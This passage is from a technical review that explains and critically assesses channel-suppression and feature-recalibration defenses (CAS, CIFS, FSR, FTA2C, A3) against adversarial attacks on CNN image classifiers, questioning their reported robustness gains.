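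The contrast could have other causes. Yan and colleagues point out that cats share many features with dogs. This alone could make the cat class easy to attack and also spread its activation over channels that are not specific to cats. The averages for attacked images also combine failed and successful attacks. About seven in ten automobile images are still classified correctly after the attack, compared with one in six cat images, so the automobile curve mostly describes failed attacks and the cat curve mostly successful ones.

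Successful and failed attacks change channel activations differently, so an average over all attacked images may not describe either. Kulkarni and Weng (2024), in *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense*, measured the two cases separately in five adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. They ranked the channels by importance to each class, for example by removing a channel and measuring how far the class score fell. When PGD succeeded, activations fell in the channels important to the true class and rose in those important to the class that the network now predicted. Other channels barely changed. When PGD failed, activations fell in every group of channels.

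Gonçalves and colleagues plotted the distribution of average activation sizes in a plain ResNet-18, and the curves for clean and adversarial images overlapped substantially. Because a defense has to work on one image at a time, a real difference between averages can still be of little use for telling which activations in a given image come from an attack.

### Swapping and suppressing particular channels

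In *Investigating and unmasking feature-level vulnerabilities of CNNs to adversarial perturbations*, Coppola and Lee (2024) argue that measurements like those of Bai and Yan show only a correlation between perturbations and channel activations, and that finding which channels cause an error requires an intervention. They ran a clean image through the first layer of a network, replaced some of the resulting channels with the same channels from an attacked copy of the image, and ran the remaining layers on the result.

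The CIFAR-10 network, a ResNet-20, has 16 channels in its first layer. Swapping in a single channel from examples made by Auto-PGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD used in AutoAttack, lowered accuracy by up to 19%. Swapping in one combination of three channels lowered it by 98%, while most other combinations of three had little effect. A drop in accuracy after a swap is much better evidence that a channel is harmful than a high activation is.

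The result depended heavily on the attack, though. Coppola and Lee repeated the test with a C&W attack and with HopSkipJump, which only queries the network. For both, accuracy collapsed only when they swapped in nearly all 16 channels. Even so, the combinations that changed the class scores most were largely the same for all three attacks. The plots of Bai, Yan and Kuang use only PGD-20, so they can't show how far their patterns would carry over to other attacks.

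The swap also shows only that three corrupted channels are enough to cause errors, not that an attacker needs them. If a defender blocked those three, a new attack might work through the other thirteen. Coppola and Lee tested only the first layer of undefended networks, which is very different from the last block of an adversarially trained ResNet-18.

Single channels may not be the right unit of analysis. Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that networks represent more features than they have dimensions by storing them as overlapping directions across many channels. An attacker can then change many unrelated features slightly and produce a large combined effect on one target. If so, the damage need not be concentrated in any particular channel. Their causal evidence comes mainly from toy models. In ImageNet ResNet-18s, they show only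 that adversarially trained networks seem to have less of this overlap, which would make channels a somewhat better unit in the networks that matter here.

The strongest evidence that a few channels are harmful comes from "catastrophic overfitting", in which accuracy under multi-step attacks suddenly drops to almost zero during training. This sometimes happens in fast adversarial training, which saves time by using a one-step attack such as FGSM in place of PGD. In *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2023) found that some channels then become dominant because they detect information in the network's own one-step perturbations, while the channels that respond to the actual image are suppressed.

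Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Overfitting*, looked for the responsible channels by measuring how far each map $f_k$ moves under attack:

$$V_k(x) = \|f_k(x) - f_k(x+\delta)\|_2^2.$$

This measure adds up the changes at every position, so increases and decreases cannot cancel out as they can in a difference between average activations. In a ResNet-18 that had collapsed, most channels at an early point in the network changed little, but a few changed a lot, and these were the same few for different adversarial examples. Setting them to zero restored much of the accuracy on attacked images and slightly reduced accuracy on clean ones. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the perturbation masks the evidence about the image without destroying it. But they made the attacks against the network before removing the channels, so the test does not show what an attacker who expected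 the removal could do.

They also changed the training to prevent the collapse, adding a penalty on the difference between a layer's activations on an attacked image and on a copy with random noise. They tried this at five points in the network, and it worked at only one. There, a sufficiently strong penalty kept training stable at a perturbation limit of 12/255, where it would otherwise have collapsed. The penalty as they define it covers all channels at the chosen point, so its success is stronger evidence that activation differences matter in general than that particular channels are responsible.

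In the opposite experiment, Zhao and colleagues picked the channels that moved most under attack and rewarded the network for making them move further. They used a limit of 8/255, where training is normally stable. Amplifying the top 10% of channels caused the collapse. Amplifying the top 1% did not, and with the top 20% the network failed to train. The network also had trouble training when they chose 10% of the channels by variance instead, which suggests that the choice of channels matters. However, the added loss also trained the network to classify attacked images correctly without the selected channels, so it helped create the division between "attack" channels and "image" channels that the experiment was meant to confirm.

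Researchers still disagree about why the collapse happens. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) attributes it at least partly to the network forgetting features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares it to a backdoor, a hidden trigger that a network has learned to respond to, and says earlier work had not explained how the separate pathways arise.

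For CAS and CIFS, the most relevant observation by Zhao and colleagues may be that when adversarial training did not collapse, the differences shrank towards zero in all channels, with no small group standing out. Bai and Yan trained their networks with ten-step PGD, which is much less prone to this collapse, so the few dominant channels in a collapsed network are weak evidence for suppressing 150 channels in a network that has not collapsed.

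## How the modules score and change channels

Bai and colleagues and Yan and colleagues identified suspect channels by comparing attacked images with their clean originals, one known class at a time. When a defense classifies a new image, it has no clean original or class label to work from, and the image may or may not have been attacked. Each module therefore has to score channels using that image alone. CAS and CIFS score a channel by how much it contributes to the class the image seems to show. FSR and its successors use extra layers that learn to produce the scores.

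In the simplest case, the score of channel $k$ becomes a multiplier $m_k$ for the whole map:

$$\tilde f_k(i,j) = m_k\, f_k(i,j).$$

A multiplier of 1 leaves the channel unchanged, and 0 removes it. The later layers make the final prediction from the altered maps alone.

### Weights of an auxiliary classifier

CAS takes its multipliers from a second, very small classifier. In a ResNet-18 it normally sits right after the last block. It averages each of the 512 channels to get the channel activation $a_k$, then computes a score for every class:

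$$\hat z_c = \sum_{k=1}^{512} M_{k,c}\,a_k.$$

The matrix $M$ has one row per channel and one column per class, so on CIFAR-10 the module adds only 5,120 weights to a network of about 11 million. Column $c$ lists how strongly each channel counts for or against class $c$. CAS uses one of these columns, unchanged, as its mask:

$$m_k = \begin{cases} M_{k,y} & \text{in training,}\\ M_{k,\hat y} & \text{at test time,}\end{cases} \qquad \hat y = \arg\max_c \hat z_c.$$

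During training, the true class $y is known, so the module uses that class's column of weights. At test time, it uses the column for the class that the auxiliary classifier ranks first. If that class is "cat", the module multiplies the 512 channels by the 512 cat weights, and the network's last layer classifies the result. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so there are only ten possible masks, and all images that the auxiliary classifier labels "cat" get the same one.

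The network and the auxiliary classifier learn together. For each batch, PGD perturbs the images to raise a joint loss. The module then multiplies the channels by the true class's column and passes them on, and a gradient step updates all the weights at once. With $S$ modules in different layers, the joint loss on an attacked image $x'$ is

$$L = \mathrm{CE}\big(p(x'), y\big) + \frac{\beta}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \mathrm{CE}\big(\hat p^{\,s}(x'), y\big),$$

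where CE is the cross-entropy loss, $p$ is the network's final output and $\hat p^{\,s}$ is the output of the $s$-th auxiliary classifier. To combine CAS with TRADES or MART, Bai and colleagues give the auxiliary classifier the same kind of loss as the final output.

Bai and colleagues describe $\beta$ as controlling the strength of the suppression, but it only indirectly affects it. A larger $\beta$ puts more weight on the auxiliary classifier's accuracy, and nothing in the loss penalizes large multipliers. They used modules at the last two convolutional layers of WideResNet-34-10 with $\beta = 2$, and at the last three layers of VGG16 with $\beta = 3$. In both cases, each auxiliary classifier has the same weight in the loss as the final output. They treat $\beta = 0$ as plain adversarial training, but according to the formula, this removes only the auxiliary loss and leaves the multipliers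 in place.

Raw classifier weights, when used as multipliers, can be negative or larger than 1. A channel with a weight near zero shrinks to almost nothing. But a channel that counts strongly against the predicted class has a large negative weight, so multiplying by it reverses the channel's sign instead of suppressing it.

Take two channels with activations of 1 and 2 and "cat" weights of 0.8 and −0.5. The auxiliary classifier's score for "cat" is $0.8 - 1.0 = -0.2$. Suppose that this is still the highest score of any class. The module then passes on the values 0.8 and −1.0. If the network's last layer has the same two weights for "cat", the final score is

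$$0.8 \times 0.8 + (-0.5)\times(-1.0) = 1.14.$$

The second channel has changed from evidence against "cat" into evidence for it. More generally, the final score of the chosen class is

$$z_{\hat y} = b_{\hat y} + \sum_{k=1}^{512} w_{k,\hat y}\,M_{k,\hat y}\,a_k,$$

and no term in the sum can be negative if the two weights for each channel have the same sign. Training pushes them that way. On an image of class $y$, the last layer receives $M_{k,y}\,a_k$, which has the sign of $M_{k,y}$, and moving $w_{k,y}$ in the same direction raises the score of the true class. The last layer therefore tends to confirm whatever class the auxiliary classifier picked.

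Bai and colleagues observed that a module close to the output learns to make predictions very similar to the final layer's. They mention this in response to the concern that a mistake by the module could spoil the final result. But the similarity does little to address that concern if the final layer is simply repeating the module's mistakes.

Using the true label to set the mask during training adds to the problem, because the last layer can learn to recognize the class partly from the mask itself, whatever the image shows. At test time, the auxiliary classifier's guess determines the mask. An attacker who gets that classifier to rank "dog" first on a photograph of a cat therefore also gets the dog mask, which the last layer has learned to associate with dogs.

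The mask also limits what an attacker can learn from gradients. The weights in $M$ are fixed after training, so a small change to the image does not change the mask unless it changes the auxiliary classifier's top class. When the top class changes, all 512 multipliers change at once. The gradient of the final loss passes through the multiplication but contains no information about how to switch masks. To find out how, an attacker has to include the auxiliary classifier's scores in the attack.

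Yan and colleagues raise the more basic objection that nobody had shown that CAS suppresses the intended channels. Bai and colleagues had singled out rarely active channels, but CAS scores a channel by its weight for a class, which can be large even if the channel is rarely active. After training with CAS, all channels were active less often, especially the rarely used ones. However, a newly trained network has different channels, so this does not show that the mask suppressed the channels that plain adversarial training leaves exposed.

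### Gradients of a probe network

Yan and colleagues wanted to test whether suppressing channels that count against the prediction makes a network more robust, and whether matching activation to relevance helps further. To do this, they needed a mask with no negative multipliers and a shape they could choose. CIFS computes this mask in three steps.

First, a small "probe network" makes a raw prediction from the channels. It takes the place of the remaining layers, so the module doesn't have to compute how the network's own final prediction depends on each channel. That prediction depends on the mask, so if the mask also depended on a gradient of the prediction, training would require second derivatives. With CIFS in two layers, the forward pass alone would involve second derivatives and training would need third ones. Yan and colleagues expected this to make training unstable. After the last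 block of the network, the probe is a single linear layer. After the second-to-last block, where the classes are harder to separate, it has two layers. A linear probe there lowered accuracy on clean images by more than two percentage points.

The second step computes each channel's relevance. Let $\mathcal{C}_K$ be the $K$ classes with the highest probe scores $q_c$. Add the same small amount $\delta_k$ to every position of channel $k$. The relevance is the rate at which the sum of the top $K$ scores rises:

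$$g_k = \frac{\partial}{\partial \delta_k}\sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}_K} q_c(f+\delta)\,\Big|_{\delta=0}.$$

If the probe is linear and works on pooled activations, with weights $A_{k,c}$, this reduces to a sum of weights:

$$g_k = \sum_{c\in\mathcal{C}_K} A_{k,c}.$$

With $K=1$, this score is the channel's weight for the top class, as in CAS. CIFS sums the weights for several classes and, unlike CAS, does not use the result directly as a multiplier.

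The third step turns relevances into multipliers. Yan and colleagues tried three functions:

$$\text{sigmoid: } m_k = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha g_k}}, \qquad \text{softplus: } m_k = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log\big(1+e^{\alpha g_k}\big), \qquad \text{softmax: } m_k = \frac{e^{g_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{g_j/T}}.$$

For a layer with just three channels, whose relevances are 2, 0 and −1, the settings that Yan and colleagues used give these multipliers:

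| Relevance | Sigmoid, α = 10 | Softplus, α = 5 | Softmax, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.84 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| −1 | 0.00005 | 0.001 | 0.04 |

The sigmoid is close to an on/off switch. It removes the third channel, leaves the first alone, and would treat a channel with relevance 5 almost exactly like one with relevance 2, so it is suitable for testing the first idea. Softplus also removes channels with negative relevance, but it multiplies the others roughly in proportion to their relevance, so it tests the second idea as well.

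Softmax is different because its multipliers always add up to 1. Across 512 channels the average multiplier is about 0.002, so later layers have to compensate for the smaller activations. Softmax also depends only on the differences between relevances. Relevances of 5, 3 and 2 would give the same mask as 2, 0 and −1, and three channels that all had a relevance of −1 would each get 0.33. Yan and colleagues write that softmax, like softplus, maps negative relevances to values close to zero, but that holds only when other channels have clearly higher relevances. Their main results use softmax, with $K=2$ and modules after the last two blocks. Those results therefore test whether concentrating on the most relevant channels helps, which is not quite the same as suppressing channels that count against the prediction.

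The masked networks learned to concentrate their activation in fewer channels. Yan and colleagues plotted the activations for images of airplanes, with the channels sorted by their final-layer weight for that class. In the unmodified network, the channels from about the 300th onwards had average activations above 0.1, relative to the strongest channel. With the sigmoid mask, most channels from about the 100th onwards fell below 0.05. With the softmax mask, most channels had final-layer weights near zero and were usually inactive. The mask therefore changes which channels the network learns to use, as well as filtering them at test time.

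The reason for using at least two classes is that an attack often fools the probe too. In an invented example, an attack on a photograph of a cat makes the probe rank "dog" first and "cat" second. Three channels respond to fur, slit pupils and floppy ears, and the softmax mask has $T=1$:

| Channel | Weight for "cat" | Weight for "dog" | Multiplier, K = 1 | Multiplier, K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
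| Fur | 1 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| Slit pupils | 2 | −1 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Floppy ears | −1 | 2 | 0.71 | 0.21 |

With $K=1$, the mask nearly removes the strongest evidence for the right answer and keeps whatever supports the wrong one. With $K=2$, it keeps the evidence for "cat" and gives the most weight to the feature that both animals share.

This helps only if the true class is among the top two, which it usually is. The adversarially trained ResNet-18 that was 46.6% accurate under PGD-20 ranked the true class in its top two for 71.71% of attacked images and in its top three for 81.60%. Yan and colleagues say that attacked images are usually assigned to a class similar to the true one, so the two classes share many useful channels.

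They also tested this by attacking only the probe. With $K=1$, accuracy was 47.24% for both the probe and the final prediction, which suggests that fooling the probe was enough to fool the network. With $K=2$, the same kind of attack left the probe at 48.72% and the final prediction at 54.96%, so later layers corrected some of the probe's mistakes. Adding a third class made the network slightly less robust, which Yan and colleagues attribute to noise from irrelevant classes.

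However, adding the weights for two classes treats both classes alike, so the mask cannot help decide between them. In the example, it gives slit pupils and floppy ears the same multiplier. The later layers have to tell a cat from a dog, which is the distinction the attack was meant to blur.

In training, Yan and colleagues replace the probe's top class with the true label and leave the other one as it is. The joint loss is the CAS loss divided by $1+\beta$:

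$$L = \frac{1}{1+\beta}\,\mathrm{CE}(p,y) + \frac{\beta}{(1+\beta)\,S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\mathrm{CE}(q^{s},y).$$

$\beta$ is set equal to the number of modules, so with two modules, the final prediction and the two probes each account for a third of the loss. If $\beta$ is too small, the probes are unreliable and select the wrong channels, while too large a value makes the final prediction worse. The extra computation lengthened an epoch of adversarial training only from 166 to 172 seconds.

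The mask can change abruptly as the image changes, even though all three functions are smooth. With a linear probe, the relevances are sums of fixed weights, so they change only when a different class enters the top $K$. With $K=2$, swapping the top two classes has no effect. The mask after the last block is therefore a step function of the image, as in CAS, so an attack on the final loss alone gets no gradient through the choice of classes. With the two-layer probe, the relevances can also vary between images with the same top two classes.

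### Separating and repairing single activations

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2023) argue in *Feature Separation and Recalibration for Adversarial Robustness* that activations disturbed by an attack still hold useful cues about the true class, and that a defense loses these cues if it switches the activations off. Their method, FSR, therefore tries to repair the activations instead of suppressing them.

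They base this on the finding by Ilyas and colleagues that networks can learn from non-robust features alone. That finding is weak support, because the perturbations in that experiment carried evidence for the attack's target class, while a defender needs evidence for the true class. The finding by Springer and colleagues that many non-robust features overlap with robust ones supports the argument better, as does a test by Kim and colleagues. In that test, a network using only the activations that FSR had marked as non-robust, without any repair, classified 28% of images correctly under AutoAttack, well above chance.

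FSR uses a small convolutional network, the Separation Net, to compute a score $r$ for each activation, with higher scores for more robust activations. The same channel can therefore score low in one corner of the image and high elsewhere. At the end of a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, each of the 512 channels has 4 by 4 positions, so FSR computes 8,192 scores rather than one per channel.

The next step is to divide the activations into two groups. A hard yes-or-no decision would have no useful gradient, and Kim and colleagues wanted to avoid masking gradients in this way. They use a Gumbel-softmax, a standard way to approximate a random yes-or-no choice with a differentiable function:

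$$m = \frac{e^{(\log\sigma(r)+g_1)/\tau}}{e^{(\log\sigma(r)+g_1)/\tau}+e^{(\log(1-\sigma(r))+g_2)/\tau}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $g_1$ and $g_2$ are random draws from a Gumbel distribution, and the temperature $\tau$, set to 0.1, pushes the result towards 0 or 1. The formula simplifies to

$$m = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r+g_1-g_2}{\tau}\right).$$

With the noise added in training, an activation with a score of 1 falls on the robust side ($m$ above one half) about 73% of the time. At test time FSR sets both noise draws to the same constant, so they cancel, and with $\tau = 0.1$ the mask becomes $m=\sigma(10r)$. This is the same function as the sigmoid mask in CIFS with $\alpha=10$, applied to a learned score instead of a relevance.

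Unlike the CIFS mask after the last block, the FSR mask can vary continuously with the image, because its scores come from a convolutional network. But its gradient can still be very small, because $\sigma(10r)$ flattens quickly away from 0. At a score of 1, the slope is more than 5,000 times smaller than at 0. If the Separation Net produces mostly large positive or negative scores, an attacker gets little information from the gradient about how to change the mask, so the mask could still cause gradient masking even though it is differentiable.

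The mask divides the feature map $f$ into a robust part and a non-robust part, where $\otimes$ multiplies the values at each position:

$$f^+ = m\otimes f, \qquad f^- = (1-m)\otimes f.$$

To train the scores, Kim and colleagues attach an auxiliary classifier $h$, which takes each part in turn. The separation loss is

$$L_{\text{sep}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(h(f^+),\,y\big) + \mathrm{CE}\big(h(f^-),\,y'\big),$$

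where $y'$ is the wrong class with the highest score in the network's final output. For a cat image that the network might confuse with a dog, this trains the Separation Net to put evidence for "cat" in the robust part and evidence for "dog" in the non-robust part.

Under this loss, "non-robust" has yet another meaning. An activation gets a low score if it supports the strongest wrong class, even if the attack did not change it, because the loss does not compare the attacked image with the clean one. Clean images also have a strongest wrong class, so their activations can get low scores too. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that FSR sometimes lowers accuracy on clean images, which they attribute to the module searching for malicious activations where there are none.

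A second small convolutional network, the Recalibration Net $R$, then produces a correction for the non-robust part:

$$\tilde f^- = f^- + (1-m)\otimes R(f^-).$$

The same auxiliary classifier has to recognize the true class from the corrected version:

$$L_{\text{rec}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(h(\tilde f^-),\,y\big).$$

So $h$ learns to predict "dog" from the non-robust part before the correction and "cat" after it. The Recalibration Net never receives the robust part. Kim and colleagues argue that if it received the whole feature map, it could satisfy this loss using already reliable evidence, without learning to repair anything. In their example image of a horse, the robust part responds to a leg and the corrected part to the body.

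Finally, the module adds the robust part and the corrected part. Because $f^+$ and $f^-$ add up to the original map, the output is

$$\tilde f = f^+ + \tilde f^- = f + (1-m)\otimes R(f^-).$$

FSR thus passes on every original activation, including those it scores as non-robust, and adds a correction where the scores are low. According to the paper, the Recalibration Net ends in a ReLU, which never outputs a negative number. If so, the correction could strengthen evidence for the true class by raising activations, but it could not directly reduce an activation that the attack had inflated.

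The full training loss adds both auxiliary losses, each with a weight of 1, to the loss of the chosen form of adversarial training:

$$L = L_{\text{cls}} + L_{\text{sep}} + L_{\text{rec}}.$$

When a network has several modules, each auxiliary loss is averaged over them. In their main experiments, Kim and colleagues used only one module, placed after the last block.

The FSR code released by Kim and colleagues draws on the code for CAS and CIFS but uses the auxiliary classifier differently. In CAS and CIFS, the classifier also determines the mask at test time, so fooling it changes what the later layers receive. FSR uses it only to train the other two networks, so an attacker who wants to manipulate the mask has to influence the Separation Net's 8,192 scores instead of changing the classifier's top class.

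### Aligned features and amplified copies

FTA2C (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps FSR's division into robust and non-robust parts and its Gumbel-softmax mask. According to Gonçalves and colleagues, it refines the recalibration by better aligning the features of clean and attacked images. FSR's two auxiliary losses don't make this comparison, since they use only class labels. A defender has both versions of every image during training, so the clean version's features can serve as a target for the repaired ones.

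FTA2C adds 10.71 million parameters to a ResNet-18 that has 11.17 million, while FSR adds 1.26 million. Any comparison with a plain ResNet-18 has to allow for this difference in size. Gonçalves and colleagues object to repair networks in general because their extra layers are much like the rest of the network, which makes it hard to tell what they contribute to robustness.

Gonçalves and colleagues' own module, Activation Amplification and Attenuation (A3), again scores whole channels and has no repair network. It draws on methods for detecting images unlike the training data. Some of these methods rescale a network's activations by a factor that depends on how much of the total activation lies in the largest values. A3 replaces the selection of the largest values, which has the same kind of gradient problem as k-Winners-Take-All, with a learned mask. It also replaces an exponential, which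 can produce very large factors, with a logarithm.

A3 pools the channels and multiplies the 512 activations by a learned 512 by 512 matrix, which gives one score per channel. The Gumbel-softmax from FSR, again with a temperature of 0.1, turns the scores into a mask $m_k$. The module then computes the total activation $s_1$ and the part $s_2$ that lies in the selected channels:

$$s_1 = \sum_k\sum_{i,j}|f_k(i,j)|, \qquad s_2 = \sum_k m_k\sum_{i,j}|f_k(i,j)|, \qquad \rho = \frac{\ln(1+s_2)}{\ln(1+s_1)}.$$

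Because $s_2$ cannot exceed $s_1$, the factor $\rho$ always lies between 0 and 1. It determines how strongly each channel changes:

$$\text{scale}_k = \rho\,m_k + (1-\rho)(1-m_k).$$

A3 makes two versions of the feature map, which differ only in a sign:

$$f_k^{\text{att}} = f_k\,(1-\text{scale}_k), \qquad f_k^{\text{amp}} = f_k\,(1+\text{scale}_k).$$

The network uses the attenuated version for its predictions. The amplified version exists only in training, as an example of what to avoid.

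Suppose the total activation is 1,000 and the selected channels account for 100 of it. Then $\rho$ is about 0.67. In the attenuated version, the selected channels keep 33% of their size and the others keep 67%, so the selected channels make up a smaller share of the total. In the amplified version, the selected channels grow to 167% and the others to 133%, so their share rises.

These roles can reverse. If the selected channels account for only 10 of a total activation of 1,000, $\rho$ falls to about 0.35, and attenuation leaves them with 65% of their size and the other channels with 35%. Both groups are attenuated equally when the selected channels hold about 3% of that total. $\rho$ also depends on the absolute size of the activations. When the selected channels hold one tenth of the total, $\rho$ is 0.67 for a total of 1,000 but only 0.29 for a total of 10. A high score therefore has no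 fixed meaning until training has settled the size of the activations and the share in the selected channels. In the trained ResNet-18 that Gonçalves and colleagues examined, the mask selected channels that the network could largely do without.

No auxiliary classifier is involved. A3 learns from the network's final predictions on both versions, through two additional losses. The first is a ranking loss:

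$$L_{\text{rank}} = \max\big(\mathrm{CE}(p^{\text{att}}(x'),y) - \mathrm{CE}(p^{\text{amp}}(x),y),\; 0\big).$$

This penalizes the network whenever the attenuated version of an attacked image $x'$ has a higher loss than the amplified version of the clean image $x$. The network can reduce the penalty by improving its prediction on the attenuated version or worsening its prediction on the amplified one. Once the attenuated version's loss is no higher, the penalty is zero, and raising the amplified version's loss further has no benefit. When Gonçalves and colleagues instead trained the network to raise the loss on the amplified version without limit, accuracy on clean images fell to 11%, about the level of chance.

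The other loss is contrastive, meaning that it pulls one pair of outputs together and pushes another pair apart. Let $u$ be the class scores for the attenuated attacked image, $v$ those for the attenuated clean image and $w$ those for the amplified clean image. With cosine similarity, which measures whether two sets of scores point in the same direction, the loss is

$$L_{\text{cl}} = -\log\frac{e^{\text{sim}(u,v)/10}}{e^{\text{sim}(u,v)/10}+e^{\text{sim}(u,w)/10}}.$$

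Cosine similarity ignores the overall size of the scores. Apart from the last layer's constant terms, uniformly enlarging the features would therefore not lower this loss, so the amplified version has to differ in the balance between channels. Similarities lie between −1 and 1, and dividing them by 10 keeps the loss between about 0.60 and 0.80, which makes it a gentle push in almost constant proportion to the difference between the two similarities. Gonçalves and colleagues give it a weight of 5 and the ranking loss a weight of 1:

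$$L = L_{\text{main}} + L_{\text{rank}} + 5\,L_{\text{cl}}.$$

FSR fixes the random draws in its Gumbel-softmax at test time, but Gonçalves and colleagues do not say whether A3 does the same. If A3's draws remained random, a fair test would have to average gradients over many of them, as with Stochastic Activation Pruning.

### The five mechanisms compared

In the table, "differentiable" refers to whether the mask varies smoothly with the image, so that an attacker can follow its gradient.

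| Module | What it scores | How it learns the scores | What it does with them | Is the mask differentiable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAS | Whole channels | As weights of a linear auxiliary classifier | Multiplies each channel by its weight for the predicted class | No, it jumps when the auxiliary classifier's top class changes |
| CIFS | Whole channels | As gradients of a probe network's top two class scores | Multiplies each channel by a non-negative function of its relevance | With a linear probe, only while the top two classes stay the same, and there it is constant |
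| FSR | Single activations | With a Separation Net, trained through an auxiliary classifier | Adds a learned correction to activations with low scores | Yes, but it is steep, so gradients can be very small |
| FTA2C | Robust and non-robust parts of the features | In training that aligns clean and attacked features | Recalibrates the non-robust part | Yes, with a Gumbel-softmax like that of FSR |
| A3 | Whole channels | With a learned matrix, trained through the final predictions | Shrinks selected and unselected channels by different bounded factors | Yes, but it is as steep as in FSR |

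## The gains that the designers of CAS and FSR reported

Bai et al. (CAS) and Kim et al. (FSR) each trained a network with and without their module, then attacked both versions. Both groups reported gains under nearly every attack. The gain from CAS varied so much between attacks that the defense looked almost useless under some and close to a complete solution under others.

### CAS on CIFAR-10

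In the main CAS experiment, Bai and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with a single CAS module for 200 epochs on images perturbed by ten-step PGD, cutting the learning rate tenfold at epochs 75 and 90. They attacked it with FGSM, PGD-20 and C&W, all at the usual limit of 8/255. For networks with CAS, they had all three attacks maximize the joint loss of the final output and the auxiliary classifier, which they call an adaptive attack. The joint loss used the same weight β as in training. When Yan and colleagues later let the attacker choose β, CAS did worse than plain adversarial training.

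They also ran AutoAttack and NAttack, a query-based attack that learns a probability distribution and draws perturbations from it. They gave NAttack up to 20,000 queries for each of 1,000 test images. The table gives accuracy in per cent at the end of training, except in the last column, which uses the best checkpoint (the saved copy that did best during training).

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 | C&W | NAttack | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, best checkpoint |
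|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT | 84.27 | 60.46 | 46.50 | 48.97 | 45.05 | 41.90 | 46.58 |
| AT with CAS | 86.79 | 61.23 | 48.88 | 53.33 | 83.32 | 44.74 | 47.40 |
| TRADES | 83.50 | 63.68 | 52.80 | 50.90 | 49.25 | 47.46 | 48.28 |
| TRADES with CAS | 85.83 | 65.21 | 55.99 | 67.17 | 79.42 | 48.38 | 48.40 |
| MART | 82.16 | 63.91 | 52.67 | 49.44 | 49.05 | 45.45 | 47.06 |
| MART with CAS | 86.95 | 63.64 | 54.37 | 63.16 | 81.93 | 46.39 | 48.45 |

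CAS added 1.7 to 3.2 points under PGD-20, 4 to 16 under C&W, and 30 to 38 under NAttack. Under AutoAttack, it added 0.9 to 2.8 points at the end of training and 0.1 to 1.4 at the best checkpoint. The smallest gain, for TRADES, is about 12 of the 10,000 test images, and the paper does not report how much results vary between training runs.

Oddly, none of the NAttack figures corresponds to a whole number of images out of 1,000. They may be percentages of the images that the network classified correctly before the attack, in which case they are not directly comparable with the other columns. But the different denominator would explain only a small part of a 38-point gain.

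### Weak baselines

Part of the gain at the end of training comes from the decline of the baseline. Adversarially trained networks tend to overfit after the learning rate drops: their accuracy under attack falls on test images while the training loss keeps improving. Plain adversarial training lost 4.7 points under AutoAttack between its best checkpoint and its last. The last checkpoint with CAS was 2.8 points ahead of the last plain checkpoint, but 1.8 points behind the best plain checkpoint, which early stopping would have kept.

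The effect was larger on SVHN, where adding CAS to adversarial training raised accuracy under PGD-20 from 42.55% to 51.98% at the last checkpoint and from 53.07% to 54.78% at the best checkpoint.

Bai and colleagues reported the best checkpoints in an appendix and concluded that overfitting did not cause the improvement, since CAS also helped at those checkpoints. This is partly right, but on SVHN overfitting accounts for most of the gain.

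They also claimed gains of 7 to 10 points for the best VGG16 networks on CIFAR-10. For example, CAS raised the accuracy of adversarial training under PGD-20 from 42.23% to 49.22%. The baseline seems to have been poorly trained, since its accuracy on clean images was only 70.32%. Kim and colleagues' plain VGG16 reached 80.56% on clean images and 47.17% under PGD-20, which would leave CAS a lead of about two points.

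### Do larger margins explain the C&W results?

According to Bai and colleagues, CAS widens the margin between the true class and its rivals, which makes attacks that use a margin loss, such as C&W and NAttack, less likely to succeed. As evidence, they plotted the last-layer features in two dimensions with t-SNE, which places similar items near each other. With CAS, the classes formed tighter and better separated clusters. They also found that training with a larger β improved accuracy, especially under C&W.

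The AutoAttack results count against this explanation. The TRADES network with CAS kept 67.17% accuracy under C&W but 48.38% under AutoAttack, a difference of 18.8 points. Without CAS, the difference was 3.4 points. So for at least 18.8% of the test images, C&W missed an adversarial example that existed within the limit. If CAS had moved the images further from the decision boundary, AutoAttack would have failed on them too.

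A wide margin between class scores does not necessarily mean a long distance to the decision boundary. Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten makes every margin ten times larger but changes no prediction. It also does not slow down PGD with a margin loss, because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient. The t-SNE plots cannot establish the distance to the boundary either, because t-SNE does not preserve distances and the plots do not show how far a pixel perturbation can move the features.

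Another warning sign in the table is that a single FGSM step on the cross-entropy loss left the same TRADES network with 65.21% accuracy, less than the iterative C&W attack did. Athalye and colleagues list one-step attacks outperforming iterative ones as a symptom of masked gradients. The comparison isn't exact, because the two attacks use different losses. But with ordinary TRADES training, C&W lowered accuracy by almost 13 points more than FGSM did.

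Bai and colleagues gave several reasons for ruling out gradient masking. The first is that CAS contains no randomness and withstands the attacks that defeated k-Winners-Take-All and Stochastic Activation Pruning. Accuracy was 53.20% under PGD with averaged gradients and 56.47% under expectation over transformation. But PGD-20, the standard attack, had already reduced it to 48.88%, so both attacks were weaker and provide no evidence about the examples PGD-20 missed. These attacks are designed for random networks or jagged loss surfaces, and there was little reason to expect them to work better on CAS. The averaged attack also used a margin loss, and the 53.20% is almost the same as the 53.33% under C&W.

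Their second reason is that accuracy falls as the perturbation limit grows. Under PGD-20, the accuracy of adversarial training with CAS fell from 79.15% at 2/255 to 48.88% at 8/255 and 2.48% at 32/255. This rules out a severe failure of PGD-20, but PGD-20 was not the attack that gave suspicious results. They did not report the same test for C&W.

The designers' best argument is the AutoAttack gains, which they took as confirmation that the improvement is real and not a result of masked gradients. The gains suggest that CAS was not much worse than plain adversarial training in these runs. But they don't support the C&W and NAttack figures, and AutoAttack never attacks the auxiliary classifier directly.

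### The Margin Decomposition test

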